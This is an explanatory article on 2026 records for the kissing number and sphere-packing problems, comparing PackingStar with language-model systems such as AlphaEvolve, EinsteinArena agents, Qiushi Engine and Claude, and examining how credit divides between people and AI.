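Most of the gain comes from one shift, which is easiest to follow if we scale the Leech vectors to squared length 4, so that touching vectors have inner product 2. Let v be a lattice vector of the next possible squared length, 6. Exactly 552 Leech vectors u have inner product −3 with v, the lowest possible value. Replace each of them with u + tv, where t = (3 − √3)/6. This reduces its squared length from 4 to 3, and it reduces the inner product of any two of the 552 by

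6t − 6t² = 1.

Any two spheres that used to touch now have centers with inner product 1 and squared length 3, so the cosine between them is 1/3, exactly the limit. All 552 can therefore be lifted together. Moving them also leaves a hole in the direction −v, where one more sphere fits.

This block alone gives 196,560 + 552 + 2 + 1 = 197,115 spheres, more than Takhanov and Yun's 197,058, and uses no subset from PackingStar. Kravatskiy's full arrangement lifts 1,016 vectors. To add the last sphere, Qiushi Engine tilted another layer of 552 bulk vectors out of the 24-dimensional space as a rigid whole and replaced two lifted vectors that were in the way.

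In 27 dimensions, the gain over PackingStar's 200,044 has three sources:

| Change | Spheres gained |
|---|---|
| Four triangles instead of two triangles and three pairs | 496 |
| Lifted vectors that need not point in Leech directions | 716 |
| A second lifted layer, at height 1/2 | 311 |
| Total | 1,523 |

There are 2,258 shifted vectors, compared with PackingStar's 4 × 496 = 1,984. Using 168 of them doesn't require removing any Leech vectors from the bulk, so each adds a net three spheres. The new record does not use PackingStar's subsets, but it keeps the twelve auxiliary spheres that Ma and colleagues introduced.

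Takhanov and Yun's figures for the other five dimensions are valid lower bounds, but they may no longer be the best. Kravatskiy's online collection covers dimensions 18 to 96.

### What PackingStar's search left out

In dimensions 26 to 31, the improvements depend on rotations that PackingStar's Filler can't make, because they produce cosines outside its short list. In dimension 25, PackingStar's arrangement and the improved one both have 14 different cosines, so the new one is just as regular. That improvement instead required changing the lifting formula, which PackingStar couldn't do but a person can do with a short calculation.

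Takhanov and Yun improved on PackingStar's results by too little to be strong evidence against its original approach. They added fifteen spheres, about 0.2 percent of what PackingStar added, and all seven of their arrangements depend on its 496-vector subsets. On this evidence alone, it seems sensible to run a discrete search and then a continuous adjustment, with nearly all the benefit coming from the discrete search.

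The later results are stronger evidence that the restriction limited PackingStar's results. In 25 dimensions, PackingStar's arrangement exceeded the 196,560 Leech vectors by 496, and the arrangement with shifted vectors exceeds them by 1,020. In 27 dimensions, the later improvement is more than twenty times PackingStar's gain of 68, and nearly half of it comes from shifting. These results don't show whether shifted vectors would bring similar gains in dimensions 29 and 31, where PackingStar's largest improvements came from better triangles.

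### Other records in 2026

Records in many other dimensions have also been falling quickly, with and without AI. Takhanov and colleagues set the record of 841 spheres in 12 dimensions in June. In 19 dimensions, Ho raised Cohn and Li's record of 11,692 to 11,948 in a March paper, and by mid-October it had reached 12,460. In reviewing recent records, Takhanov and Yun credit AI systems with those in 11 dimensions but don't mention AI in connection with the 841-sphere record or Ho's result.

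AI did much of the work in dimensions 32 to 39. Yang and colleagues raised all eight bounds in September, and Lin raised seven of them again in October:

| Dimension | Before Yang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 346,944 | 347,584 | 352,320 |
| 33 | 362,048 | 363,968 | 370,240 |
| 34 | 381,124 | 384,196 | 390,980 |
| 35 | 409,548 | 409,676 | 415,308 |
| 36 | 484,568 | 484,760 | no change |
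| 37 | 496,232 | 498,024 | 499,816 |
| 38 | 591,612 | 591,900 | 605,322 |
| 39 | 756,116 | 763,668 | 768,916 |

Except in dimension 38, Lin's arrangements use a construction from 1998. It relies mainly on a collection of sets of eight coordinates, in which any two sets share at most four coordinates. Each set contributes 128 spheres. In 32 dimensions, Lin found 1,713 such sets, which contribute 128 × 1,713 = 219,264 spheres. Simpler layers add 131,072 and 1,984 more, for a total of 352,320.

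Lin chose the dimensions, directed the work and reviewed the results. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed and programmed several of the search methods, ran the searches, wrote the checking programs and drafted the paper. The searches took about a day and a half on a laptop and four servers that together had 760 processor cores.

One of Claude's methods resembles the way PackingStar's Corrector and Filler take turns. It deletes a large part of the best collection, rebuilds it with a local search and keeps the result if it is larger. In 32 dimensions, an ordinary local search had stalled at 1,696 sets. The program kept 622 of them and rebuilt the collection to 1,706 within three minutes. It chose what to delete partly at random, without a trained network. This shows that deleting and rebuilding can break records without any learning, but it doesn't settle whether training the Corrector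 helped PackingStar, because the problem is different.

The 38-dimensional record shows that a first AI result can leave a lot of room for improvement. Yang and colleagues had added 144 pairs of opposite vectors to an arrangement by Kravatskiy. There are 8,386,560 candidate pairs, and Claude proved that each conflicts with only 11,178 others. Even adding compatible pairs in any order until no more fit must therefore give at least 751 pairs, and Lin's search found 6,855.

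In dimensions 49 to 61, the records come from the same construction as the 197,058 spheres in 25 dimensions. A 48-dimensional lattice with 52,416,000 shortest vectors takes the place of the Leech lattice. For 49 dimensions, Kamenetsky lifts 7,193 pairs of opposite vectors to height 1/2 and adds the two poles, which gives

52,416,000 + 2 × 7,193 + 2 = 52,430,388.

Higher dimensions have room for many rotated or reflected copies of this set, and the task is to choose copies that overlap as little as possible. In 61 dimensions, Kamenetsky uses 577 copies and reaches 60,057,914 spheres, 159,220 more than the previous record.

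AI contributed the starting point for these records. Qiushi Engine had enlarged one of Kravatskiy's sets to 7,077 pairs, and Kamenetsky then used local search to add 125 pairs and remove 9. With the resulting 7,193 pairs, the construction can give at most 60,717,876 spheres in 61 dimensions, even if none of the copies overlap. Kamenetsky's arrangement has 98.9 percent of that limit, so a much larger gain would require a larger set or a different construction.

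## How does PackingStar compare with other AI systems?

PackingStar was built specifically to find kissing configurations and similar arrangements. Most other AI systems that have set kissing number records use general language models, which write and run their own search programs. In the year after PackingStar's first results, these systems set more records than PackingStar had and beat its results in dimensions 25 and 27.

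### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. AlphaEvolve uses Google's language model Gemini to improve computer programs. The model rewrites a search program, the program runs, and an automatic test scores the result. The model then rewrites the highest-scoring programs, and the cycle repeats. The model writes only the search programs, which then move the spheres.

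A kissing configuration is either valid or invalid, which gives a search nothing to improve gradually. One solution is to measure how much the spheres overlap, as Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) do in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, following AlphaEvolve. For a fixed number of balls of radius 1 touching the central ball, the score is the sum of

max(0, 2 − d)

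over all pairs, where d is the distance between the two centres. It is 0 exactly when no balls overlap.

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) resembles PackingStar in using reinforcement learning, which it applied to finding faster ways to multiply matrices. DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) instead combined a language model with an evolutionary search over programs, and AlphaEvolve extended that idea to more problems. The language-model approach is easier to adapt to a new problem because it mainly needs a new scoring program, whereas PackingStar's cosine tables and Corrector network work only for arrangements of vectors.

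### How AI agents reached 604 in 11 dimensions

The next records in 11 dimensions came from EinsteinArena, a website that the company Together AI launched with Stanford researchers on 19 March 2026. Its users are AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan, write code and act. They can download the best solution to each problem, submit a better one and discuss methods in a forum. The kissing problem was one of 15 problems on the site in May, most of which came from AlphaEvolve's collection.

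The agents first tried to place 594 spheres. Early submissions got stuck at a total overlap of about 0.156. On 8 April, an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a different arrangement with an overlap of about 0.012. Other agents downloaded it and reduced the overlap by many orders of magnitude, while keeping the same 17,088 pairs of spheres touching or nearly touching.

Even a tiny overlap makes an arrangement invalid. Two balls touch when the inner product of their centres is exactly 2, so to remove any overlap, an agent called KawaiiCorgi treated each pair's difference from 2 as an error. It minimized the sum of the squared errors with LSQR, a standard algorithm, which reduced the overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰. Most inner products were then almost exactly whole numbers, such as −2, 0 or 1, so the agent rounded them and got an arrangement with no overlap.

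The organisers also had to upgrade the test program, because ordinary 16-digit arithmetic can't detect such small overlaps. According to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), they did this overnight while the agents were competing. The program now calculates with up to 80 digits.

The same method reached 600 spheres fairly easily. All the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres shared 496 vectors, which are unrelated to PackingStar's Leech subsets of the same size. An agent then looked for extra vectors with irrational coordinates and found 108 that fit with the 496, bringing the record to 604 by 11 April.

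Bianchi and colleagues present this as a collaboration between independent agents. That description fits the step to 594 spheres better than the step to 604, because the organisers themselves had agents extend the 594-sphere result. EinsteinArena also doesn't require agents to disclose who runs them, so it is hard to tell how much guidance people gave.

### Why the 604 spheres fit

The arrangement is simple enough to check by hand. Before scaling, its vectors have 11 coordinates and squared length 4, so no two may have an inner product above 2. The construction groups the first eight coordinates into four pairs. In the last three coordinates, it uses three perpendicular unit vectors:

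u₁ = (2, 1, 2)/3, u₂ = (2, −2, −1)/3, u₃ = (1, 2, −2)/3.

| Vectors | Number |
|---|---|
| ±2 in one of the first eight coordinates | 8 × 2 = 16 |
| ±1 in four coordinates, for 30 chosen sets of four | 30 × 16 = 480 |
| ±1 in both coordinates of a pair, plus ±√2 uⱼ | 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 |
| √2(±uᵢ ± uⱼ) | 3 × 4 = 12 |

The first two rows are the 496 shared vectors. Any two of the 30 sets share at most two coordinates, so vectors on different sets have an inner product of at most 2. Vectors on the same set differ in at least one sign, so their inner product is also at most 3 − 1 = 2.

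Six of the sets consist of two whole pairs. Each of the other 24 contains one of the last three coordinates and one coordinate from each of three pairs. A vector from the third row has at most one of its ±1 entries in such a set, which contributes at most 1 to the inner product. The last three coordinates contribute at most √2 × 2/3, or about 0.94, so the total is at most about 1.94. Tilting u₁, u₂ and u₃ away from the coordinate axes makes the 96 vectors fit. If they pointed along the axes, the total could reach 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and some spheres would overlap. The inner products in the remaining cases are also at most 2.

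PackingStar would have had difficulty finding this arrangement. Since 1.94 is less than 2, u₁, u₂ and u₃ can rotate slightly together without causing an overlap. Contacts between spheres therefore don't fix all the cosines, and a simulation based on contacts is unlikely to produce these values.

A search limited to rational cosines, like PackingStar's in 13 dimensions, couldn't find the arrangement at any angle. Finding it would require all nine coordinates of √2 u₁, √2 u₂ and √2 u₃ to be rational. The box they span would then have a rational volume, but its volume is 2√2, which is irrational.

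### What mathematicians did without AI

Mikhail Ganzhinov had already raised the record in 11 dimensions, which had stood at 582 for about 40 years, to 592. He also reached 510 in 10 dimensions and 1,932 in 14. He told Aalto University that he had made the problem smaller by considering only highly symmetric arrangements.

Symmetry helps because it makes many cosines equal. If an arrangement's symmetries can carry any vector to any other, every vector has the same set of cosines with the rest, so checking one vector is enough. For 1,000 vectors, that means 999 cosines instead of 499,500.

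Ganzhinov's records in 10 and 14 dimensions were still the best known in September 2026. In October 2025, he predicted that the bound in 11 dimensions could go "well beyond 600", and six months later the agents passed 600 by a small margin.

Cohn and Li set their records in dimensions 17 to 21 by switching from an even to an odd number of minus signs. The argument is simplest in dimensions 19 to 21, where the starting vectors have squared length 8, so the inner product of any two can be at most 4. Some of these vectors have two entries equal to ±2, and the others have ±1 on certain sets of eight coordinates.

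Cohn and Li then added vectors in which every coordinate is √(8/n) or −√(8/n), where n is the dimension. They chose the signs so that each new vector has an even number of minus signs on every set of eight. An old vector has an odd number there, so the two must disagree in at least one place. Their inner product is at most

(7 − 1)√(8/n) = 6√(8/n),

which is at most 4 from 18 dimensions upward. If the old vectors had an even number of minus signs, all eight signs could agree. The inner product could then be 8√(8/n), which is too large below 32 dimensions.

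An error-correcting code supplies 1,024 new vectors in 19 dimensions and 2,048 each in 20 and 21, all far enough apart for a kissing arrangement. The proof doesn't depend on a computer. Some of the new cosines, such as √(2/n), don't occur in the Leech configuration, so a search limited to Leech cosines would have missed these arrangements.

### Are cosines better than coordinates?

In the preprint version current in February 2026, Ma and colleagues argued that AlphaEvolve's use of coordinates was a weakness. They wrote that coordinate searches are numerically unstable and don't scale to high dimensions, and that the 593-sphere arrangement lacks structure. They also wrote that PackingStar creates geometry, while AlphaEvolve optimizes it.

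The concern about instability was partly justified, since EinsteinArena's organisers needed 80-digit arithmetic to test submissions. But the agents got around the problem within days by rounding a nearly valid arrangement to an exact one.

Both approaches have trouble scaling because it is hard to find a good arrangement of hundreds of thousands of spheres. AlphaEvolve hasn't been shown to do this, but PackingStar didn't start from scratch in dimensions 25 to 31 either, because it selected vectors from the Leech lattice. Coordinates also work in these dimensions when given a good starting point. Takhanov and Yun used them to add spheres to PackingStar's configurations.

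The 604-sphere arrangement is strong evidence against the claim about structure. The agents found it by optimizing coordinates, starting with the same kind of overlap score as AlphaEvolve, yet it has a short description. Takhanov calls it a "particularly attractive example" of an AI record and notes that machine-generated data can become a construction that mathematicians can analyze and reuse. Kamenetsky has used 604 spheres in 11 dimensions as a component of the record in 59 dimensions. His method needs opposite pairs, which the 604 spheres include but the record arrangement of 841 spheres in 12 dimensions doesn't.

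The distinction between optimizing and creating is also doubtful. PackingStar set its seven kissing records by improving the components of Leech lifting, a 2011 construction, so those records are optimization within a known framework. Its less symmetric arrangements with stricter cosine limits are a better example of new geometry.

In the latest version of the preprint, Ma and colleagues are more generous to other AI systems. They call PackingStar "complementary" to systems such as AlphaEvolve, which they credit with showing that general-purpose AI search can produce new kissing configurations. They still write that using the Gram matrix avoids numerical instability, and their table of known kissing numbers still lists 593 in 11 dimensions, where they report no result of their own.

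### OpenAI's upper bound for sphere packing

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra, a general-purpose model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, one was a set of new upper bounds on the density of sphere packings in high dimensions, "down to the Cohn–Elkies threshold". In *OpenAI cracks the hidden math*, Murtagh writes that this broke a 48-year-old barrier.

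The density of a packing is the fraction of space that the balls fill. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies adapted Delsarte's linear-programming bound to density by replacing the polynomial with a function of distance. Every suitable function gives an upper bound on the density. Viazovska found one that gives the exact maximum in eight dimensions, but in most dimensions nobody knows the best function. The Cohn–Elkies threshold is the lowest bound that any such function can give.

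According to *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound* (2026), the threshold in n dimensions shrinks roughly like 2^(−0.6044n) as n grows. Grigory Kabatyanskii and Vladimir Levenshtein proved the previous general bound in 1978, and it shrinks like 2^(−0.5990n). In 1,000 dimensions, this difference in the exponent makes the bound about 40 times lower. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that nobody had improved the general bound in between.

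PackingStar's records are lower bounds, which anyone can check by calculating cosines. Astra's result is an upper bound, so checking it requires following the reasoning. The model also wrote the proof in the language Lean so that a computer can verify every step.

The new bound doesn't come with a denser packing. Aubrun (2026), in *Sphere Packings in Higher Dimension (after Boaz Klartag)*, notes that in large dimensions n, nobody knows an explicit lattice packing with density above 2^(−n). The gap between the densest known packings and the upper bound therefore still grows exponentially with n.

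Astra also proved stronger upper bounds for high-dimensional spherical codes, which include kissing configurations. OpenAI's announcement gives no new figure for specific dimensions such as 25.

### General models and geometric constructions

General-purpose models have produced geometric constructions too. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture that, among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly 1 apart grows barely faster than n. According to OpenAI, the model's proof constructs sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

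Searching through lists of points would not have worked here, because the extra factor n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹. The result needed a proof about infinitely many arrangements. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the model's task as "a straightforward query to a chatbot".

In September, Qiushi Engine raised kissing number records in 19 dimensions, compared with seven for PackingStar. Qiushi Engine is based on language models, and its developers had previously used it for physics experiments with light. Yang and colleagues emphasize that it can change how it represents a problem when a search stops making progress.

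The record in 45 dimensions is a good example. It starts from a 48-dimensional lattice. The construction fixes three lattice vectors that are not among the shortest, keeps the shortest vectors that have certain inner products with them, and projects these into the 45 remaining dimensions. Qiushi Engine proved that the number of spheres is exactly

7,377,408 + 9m,

where m counts the shortest vectors with one other combination of inner products. This replaces a count in the millions with a search for a few hundred vectors. The best choice it found has m = 298, which gives 7,380,090 spheres.

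Most of Qiushi Engine's records fell within six weeks, when Lin and Kamenetsky each beat seven of them. Like Lin, Kamenetsky used a general-purpose AI agent, which wrote the code, ran the searches and drafted the paper.

This suggests that a purpose-built system no longer has a clear advantage in finding new records. A team no longer has to spend months designing one, because a language model can write a specialised search for each problem and replace that search if it gets stuck. Kamenetsky's search, for example, repeatedly exchanges a few lattice vectors for a larger compatible set, which would be useless for most other problems.

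The comparison isn't entirely fair to PackingStar, because the later systems could use earlier results, as Qiushi Engine did in 25 and 27 dimensions. Nobody has published a test that gives PackingStar and a general-purpose agent the same starting information and computing power.

| System or people | Method | Problem | Gain | How checked | Since surpassed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganzhinov (2022) | Search among highly symmetric arrangements | Kissing number, dimensions 10, 11 and 14 | New records of 510, 592 and 1,932 | Cosines of explicit vectors | In dimension 11 |
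| Cohn and Li (2024) | Odd numbers of minus signs | Kissing number, dimensions 17–21 | 256 to 2,048 spheres | Proof by hand, plus a program | In dimension 19, at least |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Language model rewrites search programs | Kissing number, dimension 11 | 592 to 593 | Distances between all pairs | Yes |
| PackingStar (2025) | Reinforcement learning on tables of cosines | Kissing number, dimensions 25–31 | 8 to 5,476 spheres | Cosines of all pairs | Yes, in all seven |
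| EinsteinArena (April 2026) | Agents share solutions and methods | Kissing number, dimension 11 | 593 to 604 | Exact arithmetic; also possible by hand | Not by September 2026 |
| OpenAI model (May 2026) | General-purpose reasoning | Pairs of points at distance 1 | Disproved Erdős's conjecture | Mathematical proof | Sawin found an explicit δ |
| Astra (August 2026) | General-purpose reasoning | Upper bound on sphere-packing density | First general improvement since 1978 | Lean | No later improvement reported |
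| Qiushi Engine (September 2026) | Language-model agents search and write proofs | Kissing number, 19 dimensions | 1 to 8,736 spheres | Proofs and exact or error-bounded arithmetic | In at least 14 of the 19 |
| Lin with Claude (October 2026) | Language model writes specialised searches | Kissing number, dimensions 32–35 and 37–39 | 1,792 to 13,422 spheres | Programs that Claude wrote | No later improvement reported |
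| Kamenetsky with an AI agent (November 2026) | Local search for lattice vectors and their rotated copies | Kissing number, dimensions 49–61 | 232 to 159,220 spheres | Exact whole-number arithmetic | No later improvement reported |

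## How much of the work was human, and was it a new way of doing research?

People chose the problem, designed the game and decided which vectors PackingStar could use in dimensions 25 to 31. PackingStar searched for arrangements, and people worked out what it had found and wrote the proofs. Mathematicians had set kissing records in a similar way in 2011, although Chinese coverage presented the PackingStar work as a new kind of collaboration between people and AI.

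### The claim and the institutions behind it

According to *人工智能助力 中国团队攻克经典数学难题* (王, 2026), a newspaper article that Huanqiu republished in February 2026, PackingStar's success confirmed a new path for research, in which AI helps to explore high-dimensional structures systematically and is no longer limited to assisting with calculations. In the article's account, people set the boundaries of the research, AI then builds and searches at high speed, and people check the results and draw general ideas from them.

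The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science develops AI models and software for researchers in many fields. It has close ties to Fudan University. The academy's chair, Wu Libo, is also an assistant to Fudan's president, and two of PackingStar's nine authors, Yuan Qi and Yuan Cheng, work at both institutions. Wu said that the academy uses an open platform to break scientific goals into parts and uses engineering to offset the uncertainty of exploratory research.

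That platform, NovaInspire, now includes PackingStar's main computing routines, which its developers offer for problems such as finding new materials and drugs. The academy upgraded the platform in March and launched Dasheng, an AI agent that breaks down research projects and carries out tasks from plain-language instructions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026). In July, the academy released an 11-billion-parameter model for several kinds of scientific data, according to 机器之心's *打破模态壁垒，11B通用底座，上智院开放多模态科学基础模型「神珍」* (2026).

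The academy's field, "AI for Science", covers both AI developed for research and research driven by AI, according to *科学智能白皮书 2025* (复旦大学, 2025), a white paper by researchers from Fudan and the academy. Some Chinese scientists distinguish an early stage, in which AI is a tool, from a later one, in which it changes how research is organised. The Fudan professor Peng Huisheng told a Shanghai forum that scientific intelligence "cannot remain merely a tool" (China Daily, 2026). According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research* (2026), the mathematician E Weinan said in August that the field had entered its "second half", moving from building research tools to restructuring the whole research system.

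By E's standard, PackingStar belongs to the first half because it is a tool for one family of problems. It meets the lower standard in 王's article, which requires only that AI both calculate and explore structures.

### Who did what

Ma and colleagues list what each author contributed. Together with the method they describe, the list allows a fairly detailed division of the work:

| Part of the work | Who did it |
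|---|---|
| Leech lifting, the basis of the records in dimensions 25 to 31 | mathematicians, in 2011 |
| The table of cosines, the two players and their shared reward | the PackingStar team |
| The lists of allowed cosines | three team members, using a simulation the team designed |
| The 496-vector subsets and the arrangements of 81, 405, 567 and 1,146 vectors | PackingStar |
| The 42 triangles in 31 dimensions | PackingStar, with some human guidance |
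| Recognising known structures in the output | mainly Théo Tao, with help from Henry Cohn |
| The mathematical analysis, including proofs | Tao and Chengdong Ma |
| The 142,155 vectors in 78 dimensions | people, using existing group theory |

The entry for 31 dimensions matters because 5,476 of the 7,422 spheres that PackingStar added to the kissing records are in that dimension. According to the list, Zihao Mao provided "practical insights and metrics" for exploring lattices and codes, "particularly for the 31-dimensional construction". This could mean anything from a way to score candidates to the idea of looking for triangles, so it is unclear how much of the largest gain came from the search alone.

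Engineering was also a large part of the human work. Cheng and Qi led the group that made the program run faster and more reliably on many processors. 王 reports that these improvements saved more than 100,000 GPU-hours, or about four days on a thousand GPUs.

The Corrector appears to have started as something a person did by hand, according to tesolchina's *Kissing Number & PackingStar*, slides that Simon Wang made with AI, partly from a Peking University video. The slides are second-hand, but they quote team members and include details missing from the preprint.

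According to the slides, the team first tried coordinates, which worked up to eight dimensions before rounding errors ruined the results. They then tried a table of cosines with only one player, the Filler, but this version got stuck at around eight or nine dimensions. In 14 dimensions, the team spent more than six months and ran thousands of experiments trying to reproduce the known record of 1,932 spheres. A mathematician on the team then noticed that the program could recover the full arrangement after he deleted a few badly placed spheres by hand. The team built a second player to imitate him, and the system soon reached 1,932.

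The experiment without the Corrector is consistent with this story. Ma and colleagues found that the reduced system often improved quickly at first and then stalled at a smaller arrangement. The difference was especially large in four cases, including 14 dimensions. Existing mathematics also helped during development. Ganzhinov had already found an arrangement of 1,932 spheres, so the team could tell that the program was failing. In a problem without a known result, they might have accepted the program's smaller arrangement as the best available.

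After the search, someone had to make sense of the output, and one team member said in the video that most of his or her time went into "interpreting the data from the AI black box". In the preprint, however, Ma and colleagues often credit PackingStar with this work too. For example, they write that it "identifies" the 81-vector arrangement with the most symmetries. But none of the components they describe computes an arrangement's symmetries, and they credit Tao in the list of contributions with interpreting the arrangements' properties. A person therefore probably made that identification, or at least wrote a separate program for it.

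This also affects the credit for the later records. The most symmetric arrangement of 405 vectors was the one that led to 567. PackingStar can automatically cut up its own results and restart from the pieces, but if people picked the symmetric arrangements as starting points, they also guided the search while it was running. Ma and colleagues don't say who chose them.

In the third version of the preprint, the team thanked Henry Cohn for helping to identify structures, and in the latest version for discussions and suggestions on generalized kissing configurations. Cohn also maintains the standard tables that list such records, but this isn't a serious conflict of interest, because anyone can check an arrangement by calculating its cosines.

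### "Without any human-designed priors"

In the third version, Ma and colleagues also wrote that they had trained PackingStar "without any human-designed priors", but this is wrong as a description of the seven kissing records. In machine learning, a prior is knowledge or an assumption that people build into a system before it starts to learn.

For those records, the team gave the Filler the shortest vectors of the Leech lattice, which mathematicians have known since the 1960s, and the cosines allowed between them. PackingStar didn't have to discover the lattice, the lifting formula or the usefulness of such subsets. Even the third version of the preprint is inconsistent on this point, since according to one of its figure captions, the game can start from "geometric priors".

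The sentence would be largely correct if it meant that PackingStar learned without human examples. DeepMind's first AlphaGo program learned from human games before it played against itself, but PackingStar had no comparable collection of human moves to imitate. Its Corrector learns from how much the tables grow after its deletions and from patterns of cosines in the tables.

This reading fits the search in 13 dimensions best. The team supplied the dimension, the limit of 1/2 and a short list of fractions they had obtained from simulations. They didn't supply a formula like Leech lifting, and people recognised the pairing of six- and seven-dimensional crosses only afterwards. The 81 vectors in 12 dimensions are a similar case. Even in these searches, though, people made important choices. Restricting the 13-dimensional search to fractions excluded the 1,154-sphere record, and the simulation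 favours arrangements in which many spheres touch.

The 704 vectors in 18 dimensions are harder to judge. PackingStar reached them by extending a 512-vector arrangement, which it may have rediscovered or the team may have provided as a starting point.

Ma and colleagues describe the project better in the latest version, calling it an early example of "human-AI collaborative mathematical discovery". But they still criticise earlier methods for relying heavily on "human-designed structures", even though all seven of their own kissing records depend on one such structure, Leech lifting.

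### Who found the 352 vectors in 22 dimensions?

In the third version, Ma and colleagues changed the credit for one result, marking the arrangement of 352 vectors in 22 dimensions as a human improvement. Wang's slides quote a matching passage from the preprint, which says that "subsequent human-designed configurations", based on patterns PackingStar had uncovered, improved bounds in several dimensions, "including 22 dimensions".

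In the latest version, Ma and colleagues mark only one construction, the 142,155 vectors in 78 dimensions, as obtained by people analysing PackingStar's data. The 352 vectors are unmarked, and they now write that PackingStar found them. They have also changed their example of mathematicians building on their work to the 867 vectors in 18 dimensions.

They don't explain the change. PackingStar may have found the 352 vectors in a later run, in which case both versions could be correct. The February newspaper article slightly supports the original credit, because its list of 13 dimensions in which PackingStar set records doesn't include 22. But the list also leaves out 18, where the latest version credits PackingStar with a record, so it may be incomplete.

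The geometry doesn't show whether people or PackingStar found the arrangement first, because it is a slice of a known system of lines that a person could have written down without any search. If people found it first, PackingStar found 14 of the 15 improved bounds in the latest version. This uncertainty doesn't affect any of the seven kissing records.

### An older pattern on a larger scale

The three steps in 王's article also describe the 2011 work on dimensions 25 to 31, which had much the same division of labour. Cohn and colleagues decided to lift subsets of Leech vectors, a computer searched for large subsets, and the researchers proved a limit on how large the subsets could be. Kallal and colleagues followed the same pattern in 2016, though neither group used machine learning.

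Machine learning had also led to human proofs before. Ma and colleagues point to work in knot theory that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians published in 2021. A neural network learned to predict a number called a knot's signature from geometric measurements of the space around the knot. The researchers checked which measurements the network relied on most, and this suggested a relationship that nobody had noticed. The mathematicians turned it into a precise conjecture, corrected it and proved a theorem.

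PackingStar produced new mathematical objects, while the knot project found a pattern in existing data. It also gave people more material to study than the earlier kissing number searches did, since the team could compare many arrangements of the same size.

Wang argues that the influence went both ways, since the team taught the program to imitate a mathematician and then learned from what it found. The arrangements of 81, 405 and 567 vectors are the best evidence that the team learned from the program, because they led people to the 142,155 vectors in 78 dimensions. This exchange between mathematicians and a search program was real, but it was new mostly in its scale and its use of reinforcement learning.

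### How the division has changed since

Over the rest of 2026, AI took over much of the work that 王's article assigned to people, starting with checking and proof. To verify Viazovska's sphere-packing proofs, mathematicians wrote a detailed plan for the eight-dimensional case and began translating it into Lean. According to AIhub's *Maryna Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026), an AI system called Gauss then helped finish that case in five days. The 24-dimensional case took two more weeks and over 200,000 lines of code.

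In April, another team at Peking University automated more of the work. *Chinese AI solves decade-old maths problem in hours, with no human intervention* (Bangkok Post, 2026) describes how the team's two AI agents solved an algebra problem that Dan Anderson had posed in 2014, then formally checked the proof. The team, led by the mathematician Bin Dong, said this took "essentially no human intervention", according to a news item on the university's website. Months earlier, PackingStar's team had needed people for both the proofs and the explanations.

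Interpretation has changed more slowly. *科技创新世界潮丨接连破解经典难题，AI正深度融入数学研究核心环节* (张, 2026) described in June how Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Earlier researchers had usually translated the problem into probability first, but ChatGPT worked directly with the numbers. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why ChatGPT's argument was interesting beyond the problem itself, pointing out that it still contained an implicit link between number theory and probability.

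The kissing problem became a test of how much research AI can do alone. On 22 September, Zhejiang University and Alibaba Cloud announced a challenge in which people chose the problem and Qiushi Engine would work on it for 72 hours without a break. According to *浙江大学联合阿里云发起国内首个AI自主科研挑战* (赵, 2026), the aim was to see whether AI could complete an entire research process, and the system can handle every stage from choosing a direction to judging the conclusions.

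Five people wrote PackingStar's code, four ran the experiments and five wrote the paper. By contrast, when Lin raised seven kissing number records in October, Claude did nearly all of the coding, experiments and writing under Lin's direction, as well as some of the proofs.

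## Did PackingStar answer Newton's question, as the coverage said?

PackingStar did not answer Newton's question. That question was about balls in three-dimensional space, and Schütte and van der Waerden settled it in 1953. PackingStar's kissing records are in dimensions 25 to 31, and they are only lower bounds, so they don't settle the question in those dimensions either. Some coverage in February 2026 nevertheless described the work as the solution to a 300-year-old problem.

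### What Newton and Gregory discussed

David Gregory, the professor of astronomy at Oxford, visited Newton in Cambridge on 4 May 1694 and stayed for several days. *Newton and the kissing problem* (Szpiro, 2003) describes a one-sided conversation in which Newton jumped from corrections to his *Principia* to comets and the colours of light, while Gregory tried to write everything down. Some of the notes survive. The Royal Society catalogues a page from 4 May about the path of a planet as Gregory's *Diagram*, and a page from the next three days as *Two diagrams*.

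Newton asked how many equal spheres fit around a central one to estimate the number of first-magnitude stars, the brightest class. If all stars gave off the same amount of light and were evenly spaced, the nearest would look brightest.

The evidence for the usual story, that Newton said 12 and Gregory said 13, is thin. It comes from two documents that H. W. Turnbull, an English school inspector, found in the 1950s. In one, a notebook in Oxford, Gregory wrote that the first layer around a central sphere contains 13 spheres. The other, Gregory's memorandum of 4 May, reports Newton's view as "there will be 13 of the first magnitude".

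Szpiro thinks Newton was counting the central sphere, which would leave 12 around it. This reading is possible but strained. The central sphere represents the sun, which astronomers don't count among the first-magnitude stars. Newton's star table of 1671 lists 13 first-magnitude stars. If the two documents are read literally, both men put the number at 13.

Others have had doubts too. Musin (2004) mentions in *The kissing problem in three dimensions* that Bill Casselman found puzzling features in the story. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’* (2025) calls the details of the conversation "possibly apocryphal". The visit is well documented, so the doubt is about whether the two men disagreed.

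### Why thirteen balls almost fit

Seen from the centre of the central ball, each outer ball covers a round patch that makes up about 6.7 percent of all directions. Round patches can't cover a surface without leaving gaps. A simple area calculation ignores those gaps and divides 100 by 6.7 to get 14.9, so it allows up to fourteen balls.

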